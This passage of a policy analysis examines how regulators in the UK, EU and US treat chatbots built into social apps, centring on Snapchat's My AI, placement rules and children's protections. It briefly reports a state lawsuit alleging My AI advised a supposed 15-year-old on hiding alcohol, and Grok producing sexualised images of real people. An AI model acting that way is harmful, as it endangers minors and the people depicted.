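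The ICO checked that Snap had named its legal grounds for processing data, including consent and legitimate interests, but not whether those grounds applied. Similarly, for retention, it was enough that Snap's DPIA stated how long the company kept each kind of data. The ICO did not decide whether keeping a teenager's conversations for the lifetime of her account is justified.

### Effective engagement or a test of paperwork?

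Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, regards the case as a success. In *Snapchat case a blueprint for regulator engagement on AI*, he argues that "proactive and constructive engagement" with the regulator can strengthen protection for users without sanctions. Some of the facts support him. Within seven weeks of the preliminary notice, Snap had produced an assessment in which it considered children seriously. It also restored the warning about sensitive information and gave parents a way to turn off the chatbot. The ICO got these changes without a long court case, during which My AI would probably have stayed as it was. The timing suggests that the notice led Snap to restore at least the warning, although Snap might have introduced the parental control anyway.

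Calling Snap's engagement "proactive" is generous, though. Snap asked for a meeting early, but it released the chatbot to everyone before the meeting took place, then declined to share its data protection impact assessment until the ICO formally demanded it. The engagement became constructive once Snap faced losing My AI in the UK. The case therefore supports using credible threats at least as much as it supports cooperation.

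The opposite view is that the ICO assessed a document rather than the chatbot. Boardman's advice to companies makes this plausible, though she wasn't writing as a critic. Under the heading "Longer is better", she notes that the ICO disliked the brief early risk ratings and that Snap's revised DPIA had more detailed ones, "padding out the analysis". The product changed little between the preliminary notice and the final decision. At both points, My AI was pinned above a teenager's friends, remembered facts about her and kept her chats until she deleted them.

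Both views are partly right, because the ICO got what it had asked for. Even the enforcement notice it threatened would have required only a proper DPIA, after which Snap could have brought My AI back unchanged. The weakness was the ICO's choice of case. If it had investigated default settings or data minimisation, it would have had to consider whether a teenager had really chosen to use My AI, and the ready text box would have been central to that question. The ICO may have preferred Article 35 because it could find the evidence in Snap's own paperwork, whereas a case on the other grounds would have been harder to win.

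Announcing the outcome, Stephen Almond of the ICO called the investigation "a warning shot for industry" (ICO's *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024)). Companies could have concluded that a thin DPIA can put a whole product at risk, but also that they can launch first, write the full assessment after the regulator objects, and pay no fine. The ICO also promised to keep monitoring My AI. The ICO's later dealings with Snap, such as the commitments it announced in August 2026, have concerned age checks and location sharing.

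### Later action in the United States

American authorities have made broader accusations against Snap over My AI, but there has been no ruling so far. On 16 January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that it had referred a complaint about My AI to the Justice Department. It had been checking whether Snap was complying with a 2014 settlement over earlier practices. The FTC said in its *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025) that it had "reason to believe" Snap was breaking the law or about to do so, and mentioned "risks and harms to young users". The FTC has to refer a case when it wants civil penalties or when a company has violated a settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Refers Snap Case Over AI Chatbot to Justice Department* (2025).

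The FTC's three Democratic commissioners voted for the referral. The agency recorded the other two, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, as absent from the closed meeting. Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson In the Matter of Snap, Inc*, called the meeting "farcical" and argued that the complaint misread the statute and conflicted with the constitutional protection of free speech. He became the FTC's chair a few days later.

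Snap wrote in its *2025 Annual Report* that the Justice Department didn't act on the complaint within the legal time limit, that the matter went back to the FTC, and that the FTC had taken no further action. Snap has an interest in that account, but misleading investors about it would be risky, and the FTC's page on the case lists only the two statements from January 2025. The dropped referral is poor evidence either way about whether Snap broke the law. The FTC never published the complaint, so outsiders can't tell whether it concerned My AI's placement, its replies or its use of data.

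Two states have since sued Snap. Utah filed its suit in June 2025, with claims about My AI, addictive design, drug sales and sextortion, and called it the first of its kind under the state's privacy act (Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah Sues Snapchat For Unleashing Experimental AI Technology On Young Users* (2025)). After officials unsealed most of the complaint, News From The States reported that it quotes internal messages in which senior engineering managers at Snap called the My AI rollout "reckless". If the quotations are fair, they are hard to reconcile with the careful process Snap described to the ICO.

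West Virginia followed with a lawsuit against Snap on 5 November 2026. Most of the suit concerns sexual exploitation and other dangers on Snapchat, but the state also alleges that Snap gave My AI to minors after too little testing, according to Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat and Its My AI Chatbot* (2026). The state cites tests in which My AI advised a supposed 15-year-old on hiding the smell of alcohol. It also alleges that My AI can use a child's location when the child has turned on Ghost Mode. That could well be true without any malfunction, because My AI relied on the location permission for the whole app. Ghost Mode hides a user's location from friends but not from Snap, which a teenager could easily miss.

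Neither state has proved its claims, but the suits could test parts of Snap's conduct that the ICO's decision doesn't cover, because a court would have to consider how the chatbot behaved with children and what Snap told their families about it.

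## What do design codes outside the UK say about placement?

The EU has guidance on placement that the UK children's code lacks. In guidelines issued in July 2025, the European Commission told online platforms not to display chatbots prominently to minors, suggest them as contacts or group them with a minor's connections. Pinning a chatbot above a 14-year-old's friends is a fairly clear example of what the guidelines advise against. But the guidelines are not themselves law, and the Commission has not announced any case about a chatbot's position. Several American states have made design codes law, but these codes are more general, and the technology industry has challenged some of them as limits on free speech.

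### What the Commission tells platforms about chatbots

The European Commission's guidelines explain Article 28(1) of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. The article requires platforms accessible to minors to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" to give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security. It doesn't mention chatbots, but the guidelines cover them in paragraph 61, on interface design.

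Paragraph 61(e) covers AI features, including chatbots and filters. Platforms should not activate these features automatically or entice minors to use them. Platforms should offer a feature only after assessing its risks to minors' privacy, safety and security, and should make it easy to turn off.

In paragraph 61(f), the Commission first says that minors should be able to see warnings, throughout a conversation and in child-friendly language, that talking to an AI feature differs from talking to a person and that its answers may be wrong. It then adds the rules on prominence, suggested contacts and grouping. Minors and their guardians should be able to opt out of chatbots, and platforms may not use AI features to steer minors towards purchases or other commercial content.

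The sentence on placement oddly starts with "For example", as if it illustrated the warning. The connection is presumably that a chatbot listed among a teenager's friends looks like one of them, even if it is labelled. The Commission also tells platforms not to nudge minors towards chatbots, and it does not limit this to cases where the chatbot seems human. A clearly labelled AI button in a search bar can still be a nudge, though a company could argue from the words "For example" that the Commission objects to a prominent position only where it makes a chatbot seem human.

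### A pin, a search button and a suggested character

The table applies these rules to a pinned chatbot such as My AI, a search-bar button such as Meta AI's, and an AI character that an app suggests as a contact. The assessments are inferences from the Commission's text.

| Rule | Pinned chatbot | Search-bar button | Suggested AI character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not activated automatically | Unclear | Unclear | Probably met if the minor must accept it first |
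| No encouragement to use it | Probably broken | Broken if AI prompts appear among search suggestions | Probably broken |
| Easy to turn off | Broken if users can only hide it | Broken if users can't disable it | Depends on the app |
| Not displayed prominently | Broken | Probably broken | Depends on where the suggestion appears |
| Not among suggested contacts | Not relevant | Not relevant | Broken |
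| Not grouped with the minor's connections | Broken | Met | Broken if listed among suggested friends |

The word "activated" raises the same problem as in the UK, where Snap described My AI as off by default because it did nothing until somebody wrote to it. The Commission's wording is harder to read that way. The Commission says AI features should be easy to turn off and that "it should be clear when they are not", which presumably means users should be able to tell when a feature is on. If a chatbot were on only while it was answering a message, there would be nothing to turn off, so the more natural reading is that a chatbot with a text box ready for use is already active.

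The Commission does not define "prominently". The top of a chat list must qualify, and the blue ring on WhatsApp's start page probably does too, but Meta could point out that the icons for the camera and for new chats are just as visible. The Commission illustrates paragraph 61 with an invented platform, SadFriends, where strangers can see minors' profiles and send them messages. An example with a chatbot would have been more useful.

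Taken literally, the rule on grouping would require a separate tab or menu for chatbots. It would not be enough for Snap to unpin My AI and let it sink down the list, because the chatbot would still be among a teenager's friends. Paragraph 61 does not cover what should happen once a teenager starts a conversation with the chatbot herself, or when a friend adds it to a group chat. The sensible reading is that the rule limits how the company arranges the screen, not what teenagers do with it.

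Snap would also need to change its warnings. According to SOMI, Snap warns that the chatbot can give wrong or harmful replies, and suggests checking what it writes and not sharing sensitive information with it. That covers accuracy, but a notice at the start of a conversation isn't enough if the warning has to stay accessible throughout. A permanent line above the text box saying that My AI is not a person and can be wrong would come much closer to complying.

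The ban on commercial steering could affect Snap's business more. Article 28(2) of the DSA prohibits platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling. An advertisement matched only to the current conversation, like the one for skin cream in the earlier Leeds example, might be lawful under that article because it needs no profile. It would still conflict with paragraph 61(f), because the chatbot would be steering a 15-year-old towards a purchase.

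### What the default settings add

In paragraph 57, the Commission explains that default settings "remain for most users" and tells platforms to set minors' accounts to the highest level of privacy, safety and security. Chatbots aren't on its list of the minimum settings this requires, but several items on the list affect them.

Platforms should turn off location access by default and, if a minor turns it on, turn it off again when the session ends. A chatbot could then no longer rely on a permission a teenager gave months earlier for another purpose. Push notifications should also be off by default. If a minor turns them on, they should concern only her direct contacts and the accounts she follows or engages with, so a chatbot she had never written to could not send her one. The Commission also lists the "is typing" signal among features that may contribute to excessive use, so a chatbot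 that displays one to seem more human would need to stop doing so by default.

If an AI character with a profile counts as an "account", platforms should not recommend it to minors by default, and it should not be able to send a direct message to a minor who hasn't accepted it. A company might say that these rules apply only to people, because the Commission wrote them to protect children from strangers. But when a character with a profile that looks like a person's sends a 13-year-old an unprompted greeting, the message arrives through the same channel as a stranger's would.

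When minors opt into features that put their privacy or safety at risk, paragraph 58 recommends letting them do so for a single session, letting them return to the default with one click, and occasionally reminding them of that option. A 14-year-old could then turn on a chatbot for one evening's homework without it staying on afterward.

### How the rule on placement got into the guidelines

The European Commission added its rules on AI features, paragraphs 61(e) and (f), after publishing draft guidelines for consultation in May 2025. The introduction to that draft, *Commission guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025), already warned that building chatbots into platforms might create new risks for minors, but its list of interface measures covered only persuasive design, time management and child-friendly tools. 5Rights Foundation's *Analysis of the Guidelines to Article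 28.1 of the Digital Services Act* (2025) attributes the change to concerns that 5Rights and other children's rights groups had raised.

The Commission also strengthened the sentence that introduces the list. Measures to let minors decide how they engage with a service "could include" the listed items in the draft, but "should" include them in the final text.

One change, however, weakened the rule on persuasive features. Under the draft, platforms should avoid such features if they were aimed mainly at engagement *or* might lead to overuse. The final version replaces "or" with "and", so the rule covers only features that meet both conditions. A company that pinned a chatbot to help with homework could now argue that the rule doesn't cover the pin because it wasn't aimed mainly at engagement, even if some teenagers used the chatbot too much. The change matters less for chatbots than for other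 features, because the specific rule on prominence applies whatever the company's aim was.

### A benchmark with gaps in its scope

By adopting the guidelines, the Commission has committed itself to applying them in the cases they describe. It calls them a "significant and meaningful benchmark" for judging whether a platform complies with Article 28(1). National regulators may also draw on them, but only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the article.

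A platform that pins a chatbot against the advice in paragraph 61(f) therefore doesn't automatically break the law. But it would have to convince the Commission that its other measures protect minors equally well, which might be difficult because the Commission has already named that placement as something to avoid. The Commission also says that following the guidelines does not automatically amount to compliance. The largest platforms risk fines of up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for breaching the DSA.

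Article 28(1) applies only to "online platforms", which are services that store information for their users and disseminate it to the public. It exempts small companies, unless the Commission has designated their platform as very large. A company can't avoid the article by banning minors in its terms and conditions if it does nothing effective to keep them out.

The definition probably covers Instagram and Snapchat, where people post publicly. Snap would have a weak argument that its chat list is private messaging and not part of the platform, because paragraph 61(e) applies to AI features "integrated into an online platform" and the guidelines contain several rules on direct messages. WhatsApp is harder to classify because its Channels broadcast to the public but most of the app is private conversation, and the Meta AI button is on a screen used for both. An assistant built into a phone's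 operating system, such as Gemini on Android, seems to fall outside the definition.

Stand-alone chatbots also fall outside Article 28(1). On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT is a very large online search engine. By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks that ChatGPT poses to society, including its effects on minors and on users' mental wellbeing. But a search engine isn't an online platform under the DSA, so Article 28(1) and its guidelines don't apply.

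The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, had asked for large stand-alone chatbots to receive this designation. It also wants the EU to add "online chatbots" to the DSA as a separate category when the law is reviewed in 2027 (CCDH, 2026). That would close the gap in general duties towards minors, but the placement rules would make little difference to ChatGPT because teenagers have to open it on purpose.

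### Has the Commission enforced any of this?

The European Commission has used the guidelines in several cases, but none it has announced is about a chatbot's placement. In October 2025 it questioned Snapchat, YouTube and the two main app stores about their safeguards for minors. It also said it was working with national authorities to identify the platforms that pose the greatest risk to children.

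On 26 March 2026 the European Commission opened formal proceedings against Snapchat. *Commission investigates Snapchat's compliance with child protection rules* (European Commission, 2026) says Snapchat is suspected of exposing minors to grooming, recruitment by criminals, and information about drugs, vapes and alcohol. The announcement doesn't mention My AI, Snapchat's chatbot. The Commission will also examine whether Snapchat's tools for reporting illegal content are easy to use or rely on manipulative design (dark patterns), according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Snapchat's compliance with DSA*. Germany's regulator for the DSA, Bundesnetzagentur (2026), said the Commission had followed the guidelines in this investigation and parallel ones into pornographic sites.

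A month later, the European Commission (2026) used the guidelines as its benchmark for judging age checks in a preliminary finding against Meta over children under 13 on Instagram and Facebook. This is good evidence that the Commission takes the guidelines seriously. It may be more cautious with paragraph 61(f), because it has worked on age limits for years, while nobody has yet shown how much a chatbot's position affects minors.

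The case against TikTok is a more useful precedent for placement. In its reply to a European Parliament resolution, the European Commission (2026) reports that in February 2026 it provisionally found TikTok in breach of the DSA for addictive design. The Commission is evidently willing to treat an app's layout and mechanics as a legal problem separate from the content users see.

The Commission also opened a DSA case in January 2026 over Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, after Grok produced sexualised images of real people. It is examining whether X assessed the risks before adding Grok's functions to the platform. Such an assessment would resemble the one in paragraph 61(e), but the case is about what Grok produced, not where X put it.

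SOMI, which has its own claim against Snap, argues that regulators should fully use the existing rules while the EU considers new ones. Snapchat is large enough that Snap must also assess and reduce risks to minors' wellbeing under Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA. The Commission could therefore ask for Snap's assessment of My AI without opening a new type of case. It could then examine whether the pin itself adds to the risk, which the ICO did not address.

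### A proposal to make the rule binding

On 17 September 2026 the European Commission proposed a regulation that would turn much of paragraph 61 into law. Its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* describes the regulation mainly as a limit on social media accounts for children under 15, but Article 14 concerns chatbots. If a chatbot is part of a social network, video-sharing platform or game, the company could not activate it automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it, and would have to make opting out easy (Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). Article 14 would also regulate how chatbots behave towards minors, wherever minors encounter them.

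A company could no longer argue, as it can now, that it protects minors in some other way. But the words "activated" and "prominently" would remain as unclear as they are now. Roeingh's list of services also does not include private messaging, so the placement rule might not cover Meta AI's button in WhatsApp unless the final text treats WhatsApp as a social network.

The European Commission's proposed age limits could change which children encounter built-in chatbots. *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* (Smalley, 2026) explains that those aged 13 and 14 could use social media only through "mini accounts" set up by their guardians, with screen time capped at an hour a day. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) points out that the Commission proposes a clear minimum age for social media but takes a different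 approach to chatbots. A 14-year-old with less access to Snapchat might talk to ChatGPT instead, where a placement rule would not apply because the chatbot is the app itself.

The proposal will become law only if the European Parliament and the member states agree to it. It also overlaps with the DSA and with a planned Digital Fairness Act, which should cover many of the same design practices, according to *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026). A company that pins a chatbot in its app could eventually have to comply with all three.

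Other European codes add little about placement. The Commission refers platforms to guidance from Ireland, Sweden, the Netherlands and France, but most of it dates from 2021 or 2022, before social media companies began adding chatbots like My AI.

### Would American design codes reach a pinned chatbot?

California passed the first American design code in 2022 and modelled it on the UK's. Maryland followed in 2024, and Vermont and Nebraska in 2025. As enacted, none of the four codes has a provision like the Commission's sentence on chatbots, so any limit on pinning a chatbot would have to come from their general rules on default settings or manipulative design.

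The rules on default settings in California's and Maryland's design codes probably don't cover where an app places its chatbot. Both states require high-privacy defaults for children unless the company can show a compelling reason for a different setting. As under the UK code, a company can argue that an icon shown to every user is not a privacy setting. That argument is weaker for the chatbot's memory or its access to the user's location.

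California's ban on dark patterns goes further than the UK's standard on nudges. It covers design that leads children to give up unnecessary data or privacy protections, and also design that leads them to do anything the company knows, or has reason to know, is "materially detrimental" to their health or wellbeing. A pin that encourages a child to confide in a chatbot every night could fall under the health and wellbeing rule. The state would first have to show that the icon is manipulative enough to count as a dark pattern, and then that the company had reason to expect material harm. The second would be difficult to show, because month-long trials have found little or no average harm in adults.

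Maryland sets a lower bar for a violation, because its ban extends to steering children into actions not in their best interests. A regulator there could argue that a 13-year-old gains nothing from having a chatbot listed above her friends instead of in a menu. The company would answer that quick access to homework help is in her interest.

Vermont's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires companies to make sure that the design of a service doesn't cause minors foreseeable emotional distress or compulsive use, which means use that seriously disrupts activities such as sleep or learning. This could cover a pinned chatbot combined with notifications and replies that discourage users from leaving. It would be much harder to apply to a pin alone, since most teenagers who see one seem to use the chatbot lightly or not at all. Nebraska's code focuses on giving minors and parents control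 over features that increase time spent on a service, such as endless scrolling and notifications. A permanent shortcut to a chatbot arguably increases that time too, but it isn't an obvious example of such a feature.

In September 2026, California banned addictive social media features for under-16s, according to TechSpot's *California bans addictive social media features for children under 16* (2026). It also tightened its law on chatbots for children that month (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). In October, New York required companies to block features such as a chatbot posing as a minor's friend (Yanes, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, 2026). The two chatbot laws mainly govern how the software behaves rather than where an app displays it.

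### The free-speech cases

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, Google and Snap, sued California in 2022, arguing that the state's design code violated the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction. A federal judge blocked the law in 2023. In August 2024 an appeals court agreed that the state probably could not make companies assess and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful content, since that would make companies judge speech on the state's behalf. It sent the rest of the law back to the lower court for further review. The judge blocked the whole law again in March 2025, and California has appealed. NetChoice also sued Maryland in February 2025, several months after that state's code took effect.

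The appeals court left open whether a ban on dark patterns restricts speech, and the legal standing of a placement rule would depend heavily on the answer. A company might argue that choosing what to put at the top of its screen is an editorial decision, like a newspaper's choice of front page. The Supreme Court accepted in 2024 that platforms can exercise editorial judgement when they select and arrange other people's posts. A state would reply that pinning a chatbot is a way of displaying a product, and that the rule applies whatever the chatbot writes.

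The state's argument seems stronger the less a rule depends on content. Checking whether a chatbot is at the top of the list doesn't require reading any conversations, whereas California's duty on harmful content required a view about what children should see. A rule that singled out chatbots while allowing a company to pin its shop or its games would be easier to attack. JCOTS, a Virginia legislative commission, studied two chatbot bills. Its *Supplementary Report* (2026) similarly recommends regulating design features rather than content, and combining privacy-respecting defaults with options for users.

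### Do placement rules take a useful choice away from teenagers?

Critics of child safety laws for chatbots worry that these laws will keep children from something useful. Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that many American bills copy ineffective measures from social media, such as age verification, content restrictions and outright bans. Ambrose, who writes for a technology policy think tank, prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

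A rule against pinning is milder than any of the measures on that list, because a teenager who wants the chatbot can still open it. But one version of the objection does apply. The pension study found that automatic enrolment helped most among groups that had rarely joined by themselves. Similarly, a prominent chatbot may matter most to teenagers who would never think to look for one, such as a 14-year-old whose parents don't use AI and can't help with her maths. In 2023 My AI reached many British girls at a time when few of them used ChatGPT. If such a chatbot were moved to a menu, it would be used mainly by teenagers who are already keen.

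The usual reply to the worry that a ban on pinning chatbots would limit teenagers' access is that they find chatbots anyway, as the growth of ChatGPT shows. That is a good answer, but it also weakens the case for the ban, because if placement hardly affects whether teenagers use chatbots, the ban does little to protect them. If placement has a large effect, both the benefits and the risks are larger. The case for a ban then depends on whether the additional users are mostly children getting help with fractions or children who start confiding in a chatbot at night, and no study has separated the two groups.

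The argument from autonomy doesn't depend on whether chatbots are useful. A 17-year-old can reasonably expect to decide which software she uses, but Snap decides where My AI appears. If she can't remove it, she has less control than the Commission's rules would give her. In its final guidelines, though not in the draft, the Commission says such measures should strike "the right balance between child agency" and adequate protection. A chatbot that is off by default, but that she can turn on in a few seconds, seems a fair attempt at that balance.

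The objection is more convincing against another part of paragraph 61(f), which lets guardians as well as minors opt out of chatbots. The paragraph doesn't set an age at which a teenager's choice should prevail over a guardian's. A 16-year-old who asks a chatbot about his sexuality because he can't ask at home could lose access to it if a parent opts out. Platforms are supposed to take account of minors' "evolving capacities", which would allow them to give older teenagers more say. But 5Rights, which otherwise welcomes the guidelines, complains that they offer little guidance on the different needs of children under 18.

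Parental controls also depend on parents knowing what their children do. YouGov surveyed 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents in June 2026. In the results Galissaire reports, 40% of 11 and 12-year-olds used general-purpose AI at least weekly, compared with 26% according to parents. Of the children that age who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in it. A default protects these children even if their parents never open a settings page, an advantage over the approach Ambrose favours.

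An app could also ask each teenager once, with equally prominent buttons, whether they want a chatbot in their chat list, and then respect the answer. This would inform teenagers who didn't know the feature existed. The Commission hasn't said whether asking such a neutral question would count as encouraging minors to use a chatbot. If it would, platforms have no obvious way to tell teenagers that a chatbot is available.

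## What do the laws aimed at chatbots themselves require for minors?

Most laws written for chatbots regulate who may use them and how they behave, not where an app displays them. A company may have to keep sexual role-play away from a 15-year-old, remind her that she is talking to a machine and refer her to a crisis line if she mentions suicide, yet still be free to pin the chatbot above her friends' chats. The British government plans to ban under-16s from several apps that contain such chatbots, which would remove the pinned chatbot for those children only because they would lose the whole app.

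### Which chatbots the UK's Online Safety Act covers

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires some online services to assess and reduce the risk of harm to their users, especially children. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, explains in *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) that the Act covers a chatbot if it is, or is part of, a service that lets users share material with each other, searches more than one website or database, or publishes pornographic images, video or audio.

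The Act doesn't cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search several websites or databases, and it can't generate pornographic content. A companion bot that talks to one teenager at a time and relies only on its own model falls outside the Act if it can't generate pornographic content, however much the teenager confides in it.

Adding a single feature can bring a chatbot under the Act. Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) gives several examples, including a group chat that includes the bot, a library of characters that users create for each other, and live results from the web. Two companion bots could therefore give a 14-year-old identical replies even though the Act requires protections for her on only one of them.

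The Act applies more readily to chatbots placed in apps by default than to some that teenagers seek out. My AI is part of Snapchat, where users share material with each other, so it belongs to a service that the Act covers. The Act's requirements for My AI's private replies are less clear. In the letter, Ofcom describes user-generated content as material that other users can encounter. Other users can't encounter My AI's answer to a 14-year-old unless she shares it or the conversation is a group chat. Snap could argue that its duties on user-generated content don't apply to replies that only one user can see, which are probably most of what My AI writes.

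The boundary has already limited one investigation. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), Ofcom could investigate the social network X over sexualised images created by Grok, but could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way.

The gap is narrower than it sounds. *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's July response to a consultation on children's lives online, says the Act already covers most of the chatbots that children use most. The main reason is presumably that many general assistants now search the web. Chatbots covered by the Act must deal with illegal content and with legal content that is harmful to children, such as instructions for an eating disorder.

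In January 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation under the Act into whether Novi, which runs an AI character companion service, was checking ages as required for pornographic material. The service had between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly UK users, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026).

Minors' attachment to chatbots is harder for Ofcom to regulate because these duties concern content. A message such as "I'm always here if you need me" is neither illegal nor obviously harmful, but a teenager could read a hundred like it in a week and stop calling her friends.

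### The plan to close the gap

On 8 December 2026 the government opened a seven-week consultation on bringing more chatbots under the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content. It already had the power to do this under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and is consulting only on how. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that ministers propose a new category of AI services for Ofcom to oversee, which could include image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf. The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) adds that the government is considering targeted exemptions.

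Companies in the new category would have to assess the risk that their service produces illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material or encouragement of suicide, and take steps to reduce that risk. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport puts the maximum fine at £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government intends to put regulations before Parliament later that year.

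Ian Murray, the online safety minister, said parents shouldn't have to wonder what a chatbot is saying to their child "behind a closed door". The proposal would help with the worst of what a chatbot might say, but it extends only the duties on illegal content. A companion bot newly brought under the Act would have to avoid encouraging suicide, but it might have no duty to keep advice on extreme dieting, which is legal, from a 13-year-old. Chatbots with web search already have that duty. The two kinds of chatbot would still have different obligations to children, and neither would have a duty that mentions attachment.

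### What Britain plans for chatbots that act like friends

The government's other plans come from *Growing up in the online world*, a consultation that ran from March to May 2026 and drew more than 116,000 responses. Ministers then had to impose some kind of age or feature restriction for under-16s under the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *UK under-16s social media rules to reach into gaming and AI chatbots*.

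The UK government announced the first measures on 15 June. In its progress statement *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned to bar under-18s from chatbots whose primary purpose is to provide sexual relationships. General-purpose chatbots would stay open to children, but users would have to prove they were adults before using features that enable sexually explicit interaction.

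Ministers went further in a press release the same day, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026), promising to restrict "similar intimate functionalities" for under-18s on chatbots in general. Read narrowly, that phrase covers only sexual role-play, but a broad reading could include a chatbot that tells a lonely 15-year-old it has missed her.

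The full response followed on 15 July. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology committed the government to four things on chatbots:

- Chatbots will have to give all under-18s regular breaks. Ministers will decide with experts how frequent and how long these should be.
- The government will work with regulators against harmful mental health advice. It will consider banning children from certain chatbots if other measures aren't enough.
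- Children and parents will receive more guidance on using AI and managing its risks.
- Chatbots typically used in business or customer service will be exempt. Later regulations will define which others are covered.

Compulsory breaks are the only new rule here that responds directly to children's attachment to chatbots. The department gives the risk of attachment as a reason for the breaks, and says it also wants children to keep the benefits of AI. In its June statement, the department described features that mimic empathy and friendship as a concern, but in July it did not propose restricting them, so a chatbot that complies with the break requirement could still tell a 14-year-old that it cares about her.

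Respondents had asked for more. In the full consultation, 80% saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship, as did 68% of the 16 to 21-year-olds who answered the children's version. Of that age group, 59% wanted restrictions on chatbots that encourage longer conversations. These people chose to respond, so the percentages don't show what the public or young people in general think.

### Does a rule about sex miss the main risk?

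McStay (2026) argues in *Intimate Functionality* that the British plan treats romance as the danger, when most teenagers want a confidant. McStay and a colleague surveyed 1,009 British users of AI companions aged 13 to 18. Of these, 78% used ChatGPT as a companion. Advice was the most common reason for using a companion, and romance and sex came last, at about 5%. Just over half had confided something serious or important to an AI at least once.

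Two-thirds of the survey's respondents said AI had no effect on their friendships, which suggests that alarm about the typical user would be misplaced. McStay describes 7% as withdrawing into relationships with AI.

McStay's estimate that 79% of British teenagers have used an AI companion seems high compared with Ofcom's finding that 9% of child chatbot users wanted company or someone to talk to. Most of the difference is probably because McStay's survey counts teenagers who ask ChatGPT for advice as companion users. But the main criticism doesn't depend on the 79% figure. If few teenagers want romance from a chatbot and many confide in one, a ban on sexual features will leave most of that confiding unchanged. The ban may still be justified, because sexual role-play with a 13-year-old is harmful even if uncommon.

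A broader rule would be difficult to write. If Parliament restricted "emotional support", a company would have to know whether comforting a child after a failed exam broke the law. The Department for Education has already written more precise product standards for AI in schools. Developers should not imply that a product has emotions or try to cultivate personal relationships with users, according to CMS's *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026), a law firm's commentary. They should also avoid phrases such as "No one else will understand". The chatbot on a child's phone could therefore be allowed to act like a friend even though the one at her school is not.

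McStay recommends a technical standard on "emulated empathy", meaning software that appears to care but can't. Its measures include detecting early signs of dependence and directing distressed users to people who can help. McStay chaired the group that wrote the standard, so he has an interest in its adoption, but regulators could use its definitions without adopting the rest.

*Children Online*, a statement by the British trade body techUK, asks the government to limit new AI duties to companion services and expressly exclude AI features embedded in other products, on the grounds that the risks are different. This would exclude My AI in Snapchat and Meta AI in WhatsApp because the companies put them inside other apps. The argument is reasonable for a button that summarises a document, but much less convincing for My AI, which has many of the features of a companion bot.

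On 8 September, Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, promised a law requiring major technology platforms to build protections for children into devices. She also told Parliament that the government would require apps used by children to stop them from accessing or sharing nudity (Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026)). Her statement did not mention chatbots. The nudity rule could still affect chatbots that generate images, but it would not affect text conversations.

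### What happens to My AI when under-16s can't use Snapchat?

The government plans to ban social media companies from offering their services to under-16s from spring 2027. It intends to put the first regulations before Parliament by the end of 2026. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology says the ban should cover Snapchat, Instagram, Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and X, but it does not intend to include messaging services such as WhatsApp and Signal.

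Ministers plan to follow Australia's definition of social media, which depends on whether a service exists largely to let users interact with each other and post material, and on whether it has features such as an algorithmic feed. ChatGPT doesn't exist to connect its users, so it should fall outside the ban.

A 14-year-old who obeys the new ban will lose access to Snapchat, Instagram and Facebook, including Meta AI in the latter two and Snapchat's My AI, which appears above her friends' names. If she talks to the same friends on WhatsApp, she will still have any Meta AI button the company shows there. It is unclear whether the ban will cover Messenger, because ministers haven't named it and Australia exempts dedicated messaging services.

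A 14-year-old who gets around the ban may have a less protected chatbot than she has now, because My AI may answer her as an adult if Snapchat treats her as 18. In Internet Matters research cited by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 13% of children aged 9 to 16 had entered a false birth date to pass an age check, and 9% had borrowed someone else's account. Snap also infers users' ages, so it may identify some of these children, and the government plans stronger age checks. In Australia, though, many children who were on the banned platforms still have accounts.

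The ban doesn't change the pin for 16 and 17-year-olds. By default, social media companies will have to block their access between midnight and 6am, mute notifications during those hours, and turn off autoplay and personalised feeds all day. Teenagers will be able to change all these settings. Since My AI is inside Snapchat, it should also be unavailable overnight to those who keep the default. The government doesn't present this as a rule on chatbots, and it wouldn't apply to a 17-year-old using ChatGPT at 2am.

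The department justifies relying on defaults by citing an Ofcom experiment with a mock social media platform, in which 95% of adults, 16- and 17-year-olds, and children aged 13 to 15 kept the protective settings they were given. Most older research on defaults excluded minors, so this is useful evidence that they behave similarly, although teenagers have little reason to change the settings on a mock platform where they have no friends. If the result holds on real platforms, it also supports turning built-in chatbots off by default, which the government has not proposed.

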